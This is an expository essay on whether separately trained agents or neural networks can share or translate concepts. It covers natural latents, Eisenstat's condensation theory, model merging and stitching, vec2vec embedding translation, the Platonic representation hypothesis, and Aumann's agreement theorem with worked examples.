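An earlier version of the theory used a weaker kind of redundancy. It required only that once Alice has seen X₁, X₂ can't give her any more information about the latent, and vice versa. Suppose the greenhouse windows fog up and the gardener gets goose pimples at roughly the same temperature, 10 degrees. Once Alice has seen the windows, the gardener's arms give her no further information about the temperature, so the temperature passes the weaker test. It fails the stronger test because neither observation reveals it exactly, but the latent "below 10 degrees" passes.

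Latents of the weaker kind are easier to find in data, while the stronger kind gives a simpler guarantee. It would be useful if a latent of the weaker kind always implied a nearly as good latent of the stronger kind. The first published proof of this contained an invalid step. In *Alfred Harwood's Shortform*, Harwood describes his attempts with Jeremy Gillen to find another proof. One of their smaller results is that any latent that is a function of X₁ and X₂ together has redundancy errors of at most H(X₂ | X₁) and H(X₁ | X₂), the uncertainty that each observable leaves about the other. This bound helps only when the observables nearly determine each other. The researchers who published the first proof announced a new one about a year later.

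### When the predictions differ slightly

So far Alice and Bob have made exactly the same predictions, which real agents almost never do. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* shows by counterexample that agents can make similar predictions without having similar natural latents.

A channel takes in a million random bits, X₁, and puts out a million bits, X₂. Alice is almost certain that the channel works and X₂ is a copy of X₁. Bob is almost certain that it is broken and puts out random bits unrelated to X₁. Each assigns a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰ to the other's view. Alice's natural latent is the million-bit message. Bob's is a constant, because he sees almost no dependence between X₁ and X₂ to explain. The constant is an approximate natural latent for him, with an error of about a billionth of a bit.

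KL divergence, the usual measure of the difference between two distributions, is roughly the amount of evidence needed to move from one to the other. The divergence between Alice's and Bob's predictions is only about 50 bits in either direction, but their latents differ by a million. With longer messages and smaller probabilities, the gap between the latents can grow exponentially in the divergence while both latents get closer to being exactly natural.

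Fifty bits is tiny compared with a million, but it is enough evidence to take someone from near certainty that the channel is broken to an even chance that it works. Some readers of *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* therefore doubt that the example shows a defect. One points out that a single experiment could decide between two theories of the brain, and that neuroscientists would then change their concepts after reading a short abstract. We should expect agents who disagree this much about how something works to describe it differently.

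Another reader suggests that a realistic agent would keep two models of the channel, one where it works and one where it is broken, and a probability for each. I find this reply the most convincing. Alice and Bob would then have the same pair of latents and disagree only about which one applies. If they could use the same channel again, a single message would almost certainly resolve their disagreement.

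The post also describes a partial fix. Each agent builds a latent by redrawing each observable from its distribution given the other. This nearly always reproduces the message for Alice and random noise for Bob. The two latents still differ by about a million bits in content, but Alice and Bob now roughly agree on what any *value* of the latent would imply about X₁ and X₂, to within about 100 bits on average. A similar bound holds for any two distributions, but gets worse as the number of observables increases.

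A related result suggests a test Alice and Bob could apply. They mix their two distributions and look for a latent that is approximately natural for the mixture. If it remains approximately natural when they change the mixture weights, it is also approximately natural for each distribution separately.

### Many overlapping concepts

A natural latent is a single concept about one set of observables. A world model needs many concepts, and they overlap. The season affects everything in the greenhouse, the watering schedule affects one bench, and a plant's variety affects only its own leaves. Sam Eisenstat's 2025 theory of *condensation*, mentioned in the first section, deals with such systems of concepts.

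The essay *Condensation* explains the idea with an information desk. The clerks keep their information in notebooks, each tagged with every question it helps to answer. When a visitor asks one or more questions at once, the clerk fetches every notebook tagged with any of them. The system is judged only by the total amount of text the clerk fetches, and less is better.

If a clerk compressed everything into one dense volume to save shelf space, he would have to fetch the whole volume for every question. Separate notebooks for each question avoid this, but they contain repeated material. If the notebooks on fluids and on animal populations both explain differential equations, the clerk fetches that explanation twice for anyone who asks about both subjects. It is better to put the explanation in a third notebook, tagged with both subjects. Minimising the amount fetched therefore tends to produce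 notebooks on coherent topics.

In the mathematical version, the questions are variables X₁, …, Xₙ, which Eisenstat calls the *given* variables. The notebooks are latents. Each latent Λ_S has a *scope* S, the set of given variables it is about, and Alice must be able to reconstruct each given variable from the latents whose scopes include it. If someone asks about a set Q of variables, the *conditioned score* is

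C(Q) = Σ H(Λ_S | all latents whose scopes contain S and more),

where the sum covers every scope S that overlaps Q. We can condition on the latents with larger scopes because the clerk has to fetch those notebooks anyway. A notebook on fluids can assume that the reader has the one on differential equations to hand.

The score is at least H(X_Q), the entropy of the answers. If it equals H(X_Q) for every Q, the representation is a *perfect condensation*.

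### Three words

Suppose a fair coin decides whether the topic is animals or tools. Then someone picks three words independently from that topic, either "cat" or "dog" for animals, or "hammer" or "saw" for tools. There are four bits of information, one for the topic and one for each choice of word. Here are three ways to file them:

- The trivial representation files each complete word under its own scope and has no shared concepts.
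- The correct representation files the topic under {1, 2, 3}. Under each word's own scope, it files one bit for which of the topic's two words it is.
- The misfiled representation files the topic under {2, 3}. The first word can no longer make use of it, so the complete first word goes under {1}.

The table gives the number of bits each requires.

| Words asked about | Minimum | Trivial | Correct | Misfiled |
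|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one word | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| First and second, or first and third | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Second and third | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| All three | 4 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

The correct representation is a perfect condensation because it always needs only the minimum information. The trivial one repeats the topic in every word. The misfiled one repeats the topic only when someone asks about the first word together with another, because the topic is then both in its own notebook and in the complete first word. A perfect score therefore requires both having the right concept and knowing which words it is about.

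### What two good condensations share

Eisenstat's main theorem is that perfect condensations of the same given variables correspond. For any scope, everything Alice files under it and under the scopes that contain it determines what Bob files under that scope, and the same holds with Alice and Bob reversed. An approximate version covers representations that score nearly as well as possible.

The example shows why the theorem has to include the larger scopes. Suppose both agents file the topic under {1, 2, 3}. Under {1}, Alice files a single bit indicating the first or second word of the topic's pair, while Bob files the word itself, "cat". Bob's score is also perfect, because the word has only one bit of entropy once the topic is known. Alice's bit could mean "cat" or "hammer", so it determines Bob's word only when combined with the topic.

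Natural latents are a special case. Suppose Λ is a natural latent over X₁, …, Xₙ. File it under the scope of all n variables, file each Xᵢ under its own scope, and leave the rest empty. The score for a question Q is then

C(Q) = H(Λ) + Σ H(Xᵢ | Λ), summed over the variables in Q.

By mediation, the variables are independent given Λ, so the sum equals H(X_Q | Λ) and the score equals the joint entropy of X_Q and Λ. By redundancy, Λ is a function of any one of the variables, so it adds no entropy and the score is H(X_Q), which makes this a perfect condensation. If Λ is only approximately natural, the score exceeds the minimum by at most the sum of the mediation and redundancy errors. No scope is larger than the one that contains everything, so Eisenstat's theorem implies that two natural latents must be functions of each other, as we found before.

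We can also get natural latents from condensations. For any group of the given variables, we can bundle all the latents that are about more than one of them. In a perfect condensation, the variables in the group are independent given this bundle, and Alice can determine the bundle even if one of the variables is missing. So one condensation contains many latents that are natural in a slightly weaker sense, one for each group. For the three words, the bundle is always the topic, which is natural in the full sense.

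The extra generality matters when concepts have a hierarchy. Suppose 36 points on a plane form four clusters, and the clusters form two groups. Alice could model the points one at a time, predicting each from all the earlier ones. This scores perfectly on a question about all 36, but to answer a question about the last point alone, she would have to read everything. She would do much better with separate latents for the centre of each group, the centre of each cluster and the shape that the clusters share. Even this isn't perfect, because a single point gives only a rough idea of where its cluster's centre is.

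### When the conditions are too strict

A perfect condensation requires Alice to be able to read each latent off any single variable in its scope. This is as demanding as exact redundancy, and some simple systems can't satisfy it. Suppose two people each flip a coin to set a light switch, and the lamp is on when exactly one switch is up. Any two of the three variables are independent, so they share no concept that Alice could read off either one. She has to store all three separately, which takes three bits, but their joint entropy is only two bits because the switches determine the lamp. *Condensation* notes that in some cases even an approximately perfect condensation is impossible.

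In 2026 Eisenstat proposed a looser standard called *almost perfect condensation*. Alice only needs to recover a latent from any sufficiently large group of the variables in its scope, rather than from one variable. For example, suppose we have many loaded dice with different biases, and each observation is the sum of one roll from each of two dice. Alice can learn little about either die from a single sum, but she can estimate a die's bias quite well from many sums that include it. With suitable numbers of dice and observations, the biases form an almost perfect condensation.

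Two agents' latents should then match one to one, as long as no two scopes are too similar. Without that condition, a small set of Bob's latents still determines each of Alice's, and vice versa. Eisenstat has only sketched these results and would like less artificial examples of where they apply.

Eisenstat also thinks the looser standard is still too strict. It counts observations, but some sets of observations are more informative than others of the same size. If Alice wants to know the shape of a coloured region in a picture, a hundred points scattered across it will be more useful than a hundred points close together. He suggests replacing the count with a more general test of whether one set of observations almost covers another. But then someone has to choose the test, and the theory would be more satisfying if the data more or less determined that choice as well.

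The condition on similar scopes is a problem for concepts of similar size. For example, one latent might represent the overall position of a tree and another the shape of one large branch. If Alice sees only the parts of the picture without the branch, she will be less sure of the tree's position, so information about the two is hard to separate. The theory works better when one thing is much larger than the other.

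Two agents can understand each other even if their concepts don't match one to one, as a random walk shows. Suppose someone takes 100 steps, each equally likely to be forward or back. Alice summarises the walk by the position after 50 steps, then by a position within each half, and so on. Bob does the same but splits the walk first at step 45 and later at step 60. Both choices are reasonable, and they have no reason to coincide. None of Bob's latents is equivalent to Alice's position at step 50, but he can estimate it to within about two steps from his positions at steps 45 and 60, compared with seven without them. Eisenstat wants a general theorem for such few-to-one translation, one that also covers models of magnets near their critical temperature, which have structure at every scale.

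Other objections concern the information desk itself. *Condensation* points out that the theory ignores how much computation an answer takes, so a clerk could need a very long time to work one out from a short notebook. The theory also depends heavily on the assumption that visitors ask several questions at once. If everyone asked about one word at a time, the trivial representation would do as well as the correct one, as in the first row of the table, and there would be no reason to have a concept of the topic. Adding a penalty for shelf space would restore the reason, but that would be a different theory, and it isn't clear whether its solutions would be unique.

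The theorem also takes certain variables as given. When Alice divides her experience into variables, she has already imposed some concepts on it, and Bob has to accept the same division before the theorem can apply to the rest of their concepts. This could be difficult if one agent sees infrared and the other sees visible light, or if one agent observes a variable that is latent for the other.

### First experiments with the score

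Eisenstat's paper describes what a good representation looks like but gives no algorithm for finding one. Experiments from April 2026 used the score to compare concepts extracted from small neural networks.

The first network had four layers and learned to predict the three-word sequences above. A weighted sum of its internal activity identified the topic with perfect accuracy, so the network had learned the right concept, but this didn't determine the concept's scope. Assigning the topic to every word it correlates with gives {1, 2, 3} and a perfect score. Deleting the topic from the network and checking which predictions get worse gives the misfiled representation, {2, 3}, because the network has to predict the first word before it has any information about the topic.

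The main experiments used the correlation rule and compared three ways of extracting features:

- A *sparse autoencoder* describes the network's activity using many features, of which only a few are active at a time.
- *Principal component analysis* (PCA) finds the directions in which the activity varies most.
- Random directions serve as a control.

The experimenter turned each feature into a yes/no concept by choosing a threshold, kept the most informative ones, and calculated how many bits they saved compared with the trivial representation.

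An artificial dataset had seven yes/no concepts arranged in a tree over eight positions. One concept covered all eight positions, two covered four each, and four covered neighbouring pairs. Each was true 15% of the time. The sparse autoencoder's concepts got 86% of the way to the score of the true ones. They did best with a threshold that made each concept true 15% of the time, although nothing in the method specified that figure. PCA and random directions did much worse.

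The order was the same, with smaller gaps, for 50,000 eight-word openings of simple children's stories, both in a small network and in GPT-2 small, an early language model from OpenAI. The sparse autoencoder's best feature was active for "once upon a time there was a", a concept about the whole opening. PCA's best feature indicated only whether the last word was a grammatical one.

PCA did best on the third test. GPT-2 small read five random words followed by a repeat of the first, and had to continue with the second word, which it did correctly 75% of the time. The shared concept was which of 50 possible words came first. Each method could use only four yes/no concepts to describe it. The sparse autoencoder's concepts each recognised a single word, so each was true about 2% of the time and carried only 0.14 bits. PCA's concepts were each true for about a fifth of the words and carried 0.72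 bits. PCA's lead shrank when the experimenter reduced the pool to eight words. The score therefore seems to depend on whether the extraction method suits the type of concept, and a method that works well for rare yes/no concepts can do badly on a choice among many.

On random passages from the web, no method did noticeably better than the trivial representation. Ordinary text surely contains shared concepts, but they don't stay at fixed positions in a passage, so word positions are probably the wrong given variables. Larger problems will also need a way to narrow down the scopes, because the number of scopes doubles with each added variable.

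These results suggest that the score is a reasonable way to compare sets of features, but the experiments did not test Eisenstat's theorem. Testing it would require checking whether at least two representations that both score well agree on the concepts and their scopes. The experimenter suggested training two sparse autoencoders from different random starting points and comparing their best features.

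## Can separately trained neural networks be merged or translated?

Suppose Alice and Bob have each trained a neural network on their greenhouse records. They can no longer compare variables or equations, because a network stores what it has learned in thousands or billions of unlabelled numbers. They can still try merging the networks or translating between them. *Merging* combines these numbers into a single network. *Translation* leaves both networks intact and learns a map between their internal representations.

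A neural network is a series of layers made up of units. Each unit multiplies the previous layer's outputs by numbers called *weights*, adds up the results, and applies a simple function to the total, such as replacing negative values with zero. Training adjusts the weights. A layer's outputs for a given input are a list of numbers called the layer's *representation*, or *embedding*, of that input.

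### Averaging the weights

*Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) defines merging as combining the parameters of several networks into one without additional training. The simplest way is to average the networks weight by weight. This requires both networks to have the same architecture, so that each of Alice's weights has a counterpart in Bob's.

Averaging two networks' weights can fail even when the networks compute the same function. Suppose both predict wilting from heat, x₁, and humidity, x₂, using two intermediate units. Alice's first unit copies the heat and her second copies the humidity, and her network outputs the first minus the second. Bob's units are in the opposite order, and his network outputs the second minus the first, so both networks compute x₁ − x₂. In the averaged network, both units compute (x₁ + x₂)/2. Each unit's output weight is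 the average of 1 and −1, which is zero, so the network outputs zero for every input.

If Bob first swaps his two units, along with their weights, his network still computes the same function and the average works perfectly. But large networks have a huge number of possible orderings. ResNet50, a standard image-recognition network, has about 10^55,109.

*Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) looks for a good ordering of the units before averaging the networks. One method runs both networks on the same inputs and pairs the units whose outputs are most similar. A second needs no data and pairs units with similar weights. Matching weights is harder because reordering one layer changes which weights line up in the next, and finding the best ordering for all layers together is NP-hard. The algorithm therefore reorders one layer at a time, holding the others fixed, and repeats until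 nothing changes. This usually takes a few seconds to a few minutes. A third method, which learns the ordering by training, is much slower but does slightly better.

Ainsworth and colleagues judge the result by its *loss barrier*. The loss measures how bad a network's predictions are. The barrier is the largest amount by which the loss on the straight line from Alice's weights to Bob's reordered weights exceeds the average loss of the two endpoints. They reduced it to zero for networks that recognise handwritten digits, and for sufficiently wide ResNets on a small set of photographs. On ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs, reordering cut the barrier by 67%. A barrier remained for narrow networks, and they also constructed networks that no reordering can connect without a barrier.

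Their experiment most relevant to Alice and Bob trained two networks on different data. The first was trained on 80% of the images from half of the categories and 20% from the other half, and the second was trained on the rest. The merged network had a lower loss on the whole dataset than either original network, but was not more accurate. Running both networks and combining their outputs worked better, as did training one network on all the data.

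Merging more than two networks in this way is harder. The original method repeatedly reorders one network to match the average of the others. *Robustness and Regularization in Hierarchical Re-Basin* (2025) points out that this average may itself be a bad network, and instead merges networks in pairs, then merges the results in pairs, and so on.

### Networks with a common ancestor

Most merging of language models starts from an easier position. Developers train one base model and then *fine-tune* copies of it, which means continuing to train each copy on its own material. The difference between a copy's weights and the base's is its *task vector*. To merge the copies, developers add their task vectors to the base:

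θ = θ_base + Σ αᵢ(θᵢ − θ_base).

If the αᵢ add up to 1, this is a weighted average of the copies. If they all equal 1, it is the plain version of *task arithmetic*.

Copies of one base seldom have the ordering problem. If a unit responds to heat in the base, it will probably still do so in each copy after a little more training, so averaging combines units with similar roles. The copies also tend to stay in the same *basin*, a region of weights where the loss stays low between one network and another, though Ainsworth and colleagues cite a case in which fine-tuned copies had a barrier between them. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025) found that methods that kept the merged weights close to the base worked well. More aggressive methods made networks lose much of what they had learned, probably because the merged weights left the base's basin.

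According to *Compositional Generalization in Autoregressive Models via Logit Composition* (2026), why merging works so well is still poorly understood. One clue is that the formula for task arithmetic has the same form as a formula for combining the networks' log-probabilities. If small changes in the weights changed the log-probabilities in proportion, averaging the copies' weights would give the logarithmic pool of their predictions. We should then expect the merged network to be a compromise that generally reproduces neither copy's probabilities.

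### How much of each parent survives?

Large merged models can keep most of the abilities of the models they were made from. Command A, a language model with 111 billion parameters, was made by merging specialist models. *Command A* (2025) reports that the merged model lost 1.8% of the specialists' performance on average, and that most scores stayed within 2.5% of the best specialist's. Programming ability declined the most.

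Sometimes a merged network outperforms every network it was made from. *MobileLLM-Pro Technical Report* (2025) describes four specialist versions of a small model, each trained for only a few hundred steps so that it stayed close to their shared starting point. The network made by averaging them scored 67.6 on a test of common sense, compared with 67.0 for the best specialist. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions, it scored 76.8, below the best specialist's 78.5.

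The gains are less reliable when nobody planned the merge. *A Systematic Study* combined up to 12 fine-tuned models, and the merged model often had better general ability than the best model that went into it. The exception was an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, where one fine-tuned copy was unusually strong. A merge of two copies scored 1.76 points below the best copy, and a merge of twelve scored 0.58 points below it.

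This might suggest that interference shrinks as the number of parents grows, but average scores can hide it. Wang, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Model Merging Scaling Laws in Large Language Models*, made 10,866 merges from specialists in nine areas of mathematics, science and programming. With k specialists, the average loss closely followed

L(k) = L∞ + A/(k + b),

where L∞, A and b are constants for a given base model and merging method. Most of the improvement came from the first five or so specialists. If b is zero, for instance, going from one to five gives 90% of the gain from going from one to nine.

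Wang and colleagues explain the formula by treating the task vectors as random draws. The average of k draws varies less as k grows, which lowers the expected loss. In the limit, the merged network is the base plus the mean task vector. Anything unique to Alice's task vector is scaled by 1/k, so a merge of nine networks keeps it at a ninth of its original strength. The average loss can fall while each specialist's distinctive knowledge fades. The curve does not measure this fading, because even its starting point for algebra is an average over all nine specialists, eight of which were trained on other subjects.

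*MergeBench* (2025) compares eight methods for merging specialist models with 2 to 9 billion parameters and finds that the merged models still do worse in the specialists' domains than one model trained on all the tasks together. Merging works better when the base model is stronger.

By the working definition in the first section, a merged network doesn't extend its parents. That would require a fixed map that recovers Alice's network from the merged one, but you can't recover two weights from their average alone. A looser test is whether the merged network can still do everything each parent could. The merged networks above come close to passing, but benchmark scores are a lenient measure. If two networks each answer 80% of questions correctly, there can be up to 40% of questions that only one of them gets right, so a merged network can match the score of Alice's network and still have lost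 some of its abilities. Keeping both networks would avoid any loss, but it takes twice the memory and, like the trivial product model, doesn't by itself connect what the two have learned.

### Stitching two networks together

Translation can link networks with different architectures. Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi introduced one such method, *model stitching*, in 2015. The first layers of Alice's network process an input, a small *stitching layer* converts the result, and the last layers of Bob's network produce the output. Only the stitching layer needs training. If the combined network performs well, Bob's network can apparently use Alice's representation.

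*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Huh, Cheung and colleagues, 2024) reports that Lenc and Vedaldi got good results when they stitched a network trained to recognise objects to one trained to recognise scenes, and that early layers were more interchangeable than late ones. Later researchers connected a vision model to a language model with a single linear map, and the combined model could caption images.

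Stitching may work in only one direction. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) shows that this happens when one representation strictly contains the other. The same was true of the seed packet and the plant's variety, where Bob could work out Alice's concept but she couldn't work out his.

A stitched network can also perform well for the wrong reason. In *Model Stitching* (2023), Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues got high accuracy when they stitched a late layer of one network to a much earlier layer of another. They suspect that the stitching layer found some other representation that happened to produce the right answers, because the two layers should represent quite different things. It is safer to fit the stitching layer so that its output matches what Bob's network computes for the same input. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure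 Similarity* (2024) recommends this direct matching as a compromise.

*Relative representations enable zero-shot latent space communication* (2022) avoids the stitching layer by describing each input by its similarity to a fixed set of examples, called anchors. The usual measure is *cosine similarity*, the cosine of the angle between two embeddings, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are at right angles. Suppose the anchors are a tomato plant and a frosted leaf, and Alice's network places a seedling 30 degrees from the first and 60 degrees from the second. The seedling's relative representation is then (0.87, 0.50). Bob's network gives the same two numbers if its embeddings are a rotated copy of Alice's. Huh and colleagues report that this method let a network trained in French use representations from one trained in English. Alice and Bob still have to agree on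 the anchors, so they need some examples in common.

### Translation without shared examples

*Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents vec2vec, a method that also works without shared examples. It translates between networks that turn a passage of text into a single embedding. It is trained on a million embeddings from each network, made from different passages, with no labels showing which embeddings have similar meanings.

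For each network, vec2vec learns an input adapter that maps embeddings into a shared space and an output adapter that maps them back. Training combines four requirements:

- An embedding that goes into the shared space and back to its own network should return unchanged.
- An embedding translated into the other network's space and back should also return unchanged.
- Translation should preserve how similar embeddings are to each other.
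- A second program, trained to tell translated embeddings from real ones, should fail to do so, both in the shared space and in each network's own.

The shared space resembles a common extension, with the output adapters as the fixed maps back to each agent's own terms. All four requirements matter in practice. For one pair of networks, vec2vec ranked the right passage first 91% of the time. Dropping any one of the second requirement, the third requirement, or the test within the shared space reduced this to zero.

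The networks had different architectures and training data. To test a translation, Jha and colleagues ranked the second network's embeddings of 8,192 passages (800 for tweets) by their similarity to the translation. Random guessing would give the correct passage an average rank of about 4,096 out of 8,192.

| Translation | Test material | Cosine similarity | Correct passage first | Average rank |
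|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite to GTR | Wikipedia-based answers | 0.80 | 99% | 1.2 |
| GTR to E5 | Wikipedia-based answers | 0.83 | 84% | 2.9 |
| GTR to E5 | Tweets | 0.80 | 53% | 13 |
| GTR to E5 | Medical records | 0.82 | 1% | 1,414 |
| CLIP to Granite | Wikipedia-based answers | 0.74 | 72% | 4.5 |
| GTE to CLIP | Wikipedia-based answers | 0.62 | 0% | 3,233 |

The result in the first row is remarkable for a method that never saw a matching pair. Performance falls on material unlike the training text and on CLIP, which was trained on both images and text. For some pairs of networks built on the same underlying model, the untranslated embeddings already ranked the right passage first every time, so success on those pairs is little evidence that the translation works.

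The table also shows why cosine similarity alone is a poor measure of translation quality. For translations from GTR to E5, it is nearly the same on Wikipedia and medical records, but the share of correct matches falls from 84% to 1%. A simpler baseline reached a cosine similarity of 0.83 on Wikipedia without any correct matches. Presumably E5's embeddings all point in roughly similar directions, so even a wrong translation is fairly close to the correct embedding.

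Training is unstable, so Jha and colleagues kept the best of several attempts. With only 10,000 embeddings from one of the networks, hardly any matches were correct, but 50,000 were nearly enough. The translated embeddings carry meaning. For some pairs of networks, a program that reconstructs text from embeddings used them to recover information about up to 80% of a sample of company emails, as judged by a language model.

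### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Huh and colleagues suggest a reason why the embeddings of two networks might have the same shape. They propose that networks trained with different aims, on different data and even on different *modalities*, such as images and text, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. They call this the *Platonic representation hypothesis*, after Plato's prisoners, who see only shadows of real objects on a cave wall.

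"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" gives three reasons to expect the representations in different networks to converge. First, the more tasks a representation must serve, the fewer representations will work. Second, larger networks are more likely to find the best representation, if one exists. Third, training favours simple solutions, which leaves fewer ways for large networks to differ.

They also prove convergence in an idealised world. Consider a network that learns which observations tend to occur together, and suppose it embeds observations a and b so that the inner product of their embeddings is, up to a constant,

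log [P(a, b) / (P(a) × P(b))].

If every event in the world has exactly one photograph and one caption, two photographs occur together as often as their captions do. A vision network and a language network would then learn the same inner products, and their embeddings could differ only by a rotation or reflection. Real photographs and captions don't correspond one-to-one. As Huh and colleagues note, a photograph can't easily express "I believe in the freedom of speech", and words may not capture a solar eclipse.

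To test the idea on real networks, Huh and colleagues took 1,024 images with captions from Wikipedia. For each image, they used a vision network to find the ten most similar images, and a language network to find the ten captions most similar to its own. The score is the average fraction of neighbours that the two lists share. Better language networks had higher scores, but the highest was only 0.16, or fewer than two shared neighbours out of ten. They leave open whether the remaining gap is noise or a real difference.

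### Does the hypothesis hold up?

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that some measures of similarity give large networks higher scores even when the networks have nothing in common. Wide networks score higher by chance, and deep ones have more layers to pick the best match from. To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions, recalculated the scores, and rescaled them so that scores typical of shuffled data counted as zero.

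They then compared 204 pairs of vision and language networks. With agreement measured from all similarities at once, the correlation between a language network's ability and its agreement with vision networks fell from 0.86 to 0.45. With agreement measured by shared neighbours, the correlation stayed near 0.85. They conclude that networks converge on which things are close to each other but not on the overall geometry.

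Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026), in *Back into Plato's Cave*, doubt that networks agree in detail even on which items are neighbours. In a collection of only 1,024 items, two networks may pick the same neighbour because nothing closer is available. When the researchers increased the collection to 15 million, the agreement score for one vision-language pair fell from 0.135 to 0.008. Given a photograph of a car, for example, the vision network might find a car in the same pose, while the language network finds a caption about the same model of car. The scores stayed stable when the researchers let the number of neighbours grow with the collection, so the networks do agree on broad categories.

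*From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) replies that a fixed number of neighbours in a larger collection tests agreement over shorter distances, so at least part of the drop is an effect of scale. This is true, but in the same larger collections, pairs of vision networks and pairs of language networks kept much more of their agreement than vision-language pairs did. The finer distinctions therefore seem to be real and shared within a modality, but arranged differently across modalities. More detailed captions improved agreement between vision and language networks only up to about 100 to 250 words.

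Shi and colleagues also think it is too early to rule out convergence in overall geometry. When they fixed the layers in advance, instead of using the best-matching pair that Gröger's correction applies to, the trend kept its direction. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) had argued that networks converge globally on which items are related, though much less on the distances. Its global measure compares the shortest set of links connecting all the items. But Shi and colleagues found that about 88% of the links shared by vision and language networks join an item to its nearest neighbour, so the measure mostly reflects local similarity.

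The choice of training examples may matter more than scale. Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, study networks that learn to give similar embeddings to two views of the same thing, without giving everything the same embedding. They prove that such networks, trained separately on different modalities, learn the same embedding up to a rotation if

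- every observation determines the state of the world it shows,
- the networks train on views of the same pairs of states, and
- training finds the best solution, which is unique up to rotation.

A caption usually leaves out much of the scene, so the first condition fails in practice. Still, the theorem suggests training on two independent descriptions of one scene instead of two parts of one document, because the descriptions share only the scene. Two parts of a document also share the author's choice of words, which no image network can match.

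With 21.6 million training samples, a text network trained on separate descriptions agreed with a vision network about as well as a next-word predictor trained on 900 million samples did. A larger version with 109 million parameters scored 0.184 on the Wikipedia test, compared with 0.154 for a language model with 72 billion. Even so, fewer than two neighbours in ten matched. *DuoJEPA* (2026) finds that two separately trained embedding spaces differ mainly by a rotation, since an unrestricted linear map aligns them only marginally better than a rotation does.

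Language models may agree partly because they were trained on similar text. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) tested four models and found that related concepts clustered reliably in three of them, but true synonyms did so in only one. Related words often occur together in text, so this pattern fits shared word statistics better than shared meanings.

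### What a good translation leaves open

Two networks can have matching representations that stand for different things. Suppose every round red object in Alice's and Bob's records is a tomato. One network might have learned "tomato" and the other "round red thing", and their embeddings of every object in the records could match perfectly, but the networks would classify a red balloon differently. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) makes the general point that similar internal structure doesn't settle what the structure represents, and suggests looking at how a network uses its representations in tasks.

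A network may also encode information that it doesn't use. Alice's and Bob's networks could both encode humidity, and a map could translate it accurately, even though only Bob's network uses it to predict wilting. To detect this difference, Alice and Bob would have to change the humidity in one network's representation, translate the change, and check whether both networks' predictions respond in the same way. A causal abstraction has to pass this test, and matching neighbours or retrieving the right passage isn't a substitute for it.

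Most of the evidence also comes from networks that describe images or text, but Alice and Bob need models that predict what happens when someone acts. Balestriero and LeCun's theorem does not cover such models, and *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) describes convergence among them as largely unexplored.

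## When must agents who exchange opinions end up agreeing?

Alice and Bob may not need to merge their models or translate between them if they can tell each other their opinions until they agree. Under certain conditions, they must agree. Aumann (1976) proves in *Agreeing to Disagree* that if two people start with the same prior, and their probabilities for some event are common knowledge between them, then those probabilities must be equal, even if the two people have different information.

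### Aumann's theorem

An agent's *information partition* divides the possible states of the world into groups, called cells. The agent learns which cell contains the true state but can't tell the states within that cell apart. For example, someone who hears only whether a die roll was odd or even has the cells {1, 3, 5} and {2, 4, 6}. The agents all start from the same probability distribution, called the common prior, and each gets their current probabilities by updating it on their own cell.

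Something is *common knowledge* if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. If Alice and Bob are both in the greenhouse when a pot falls, and each sees the other there, the fall is common knowledge.

To find which events are common knowledge, start with the true state and add every state in the same cell of Alice's partition, because she can't rule those out. For each state you now have, add every state in the same cell of Bob's partition, then do the same for Alice again, and continue until nothing new appears. Call the resulting set M. An event is common knowledge exactly when it holds in every state in M.

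The proof takes only a few lines. Suppose it is common knowledge that Alice gives the event E probability a and Bob gives it probability b. If M contains one state from a cell of Alice's, it contains the whole cell, so M consists of complete cells C₁, C₂, and so on. In each of them she gives E probability a, which means that

P(E ∩ Cⱼ) = a × P(Cⱼ).

Adding these up over all the cells gives P(E ∩ M) = a × P(M). M is also made up of whole cells of Bob's, so the same argument gives P(E ∩ M) = b × P(M). Therefore a = b.

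Alice and Bob can know each other's probabilities and still disagree. In Aumann's counterexample, there are four equally likely states, and both assign a probability to the event {1, 4}. Alice learns only whether the state is in {1, 2} or {3, 4}, and Bob learns only whether it is in {1, 2, 3} or {4}. If the true state is 1, Alice's probability is 1/2 and Bob's is 1/3. Alice knows Bob's, because it is 1/3 in both of the states she considers possible. Bob knows hers, because it is 1/2 in every state. But Bob can't rule out state 3, where Alice would not know whether his probability was 1/3 or 1. Their probabilities are therefore not common knowledge, so they can differ.

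People who respect each other often disagree openly, so at least one of the theorem's conditions must fail in practice. Aumann considers whether this counts against John Harsanyi's view that rational people's probabilities differ only because they have different information. He finds the evidence inconclusive, because people may suspect each other of systematic errors in reasoning.

### Reaching agreement by talking

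The theorem doesn't explain how Alice and Bob reach agreement. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved in 1982 that if two agents with a common prior and finitely many states take turns stating their probabilities for an event, they agree after a finite number of turns. They restate this result in *Rational Dialogues* (2023).

Their 1982 example has nine equally likely states. Alice's cells are {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} and {7, 8, 9}. Bob's are {1, 2, 3, 4}, {5, 6, 7, 8} and {9}. The event is {3, 4} and the true state is 1.

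| Speaker | Probability stated | States this rules out | States left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 1/3 | 7, 8 and 9, where she would have said 0 | 1 to 6 |
| Bob | 1/2 | 5 and 6, where he would have said 0 | 1 to 4 |
| Alice | 1/3 | 4, where she would have said 1 | 1 to 3 |
| Bob | 1/3 | None | 1 to 3 |

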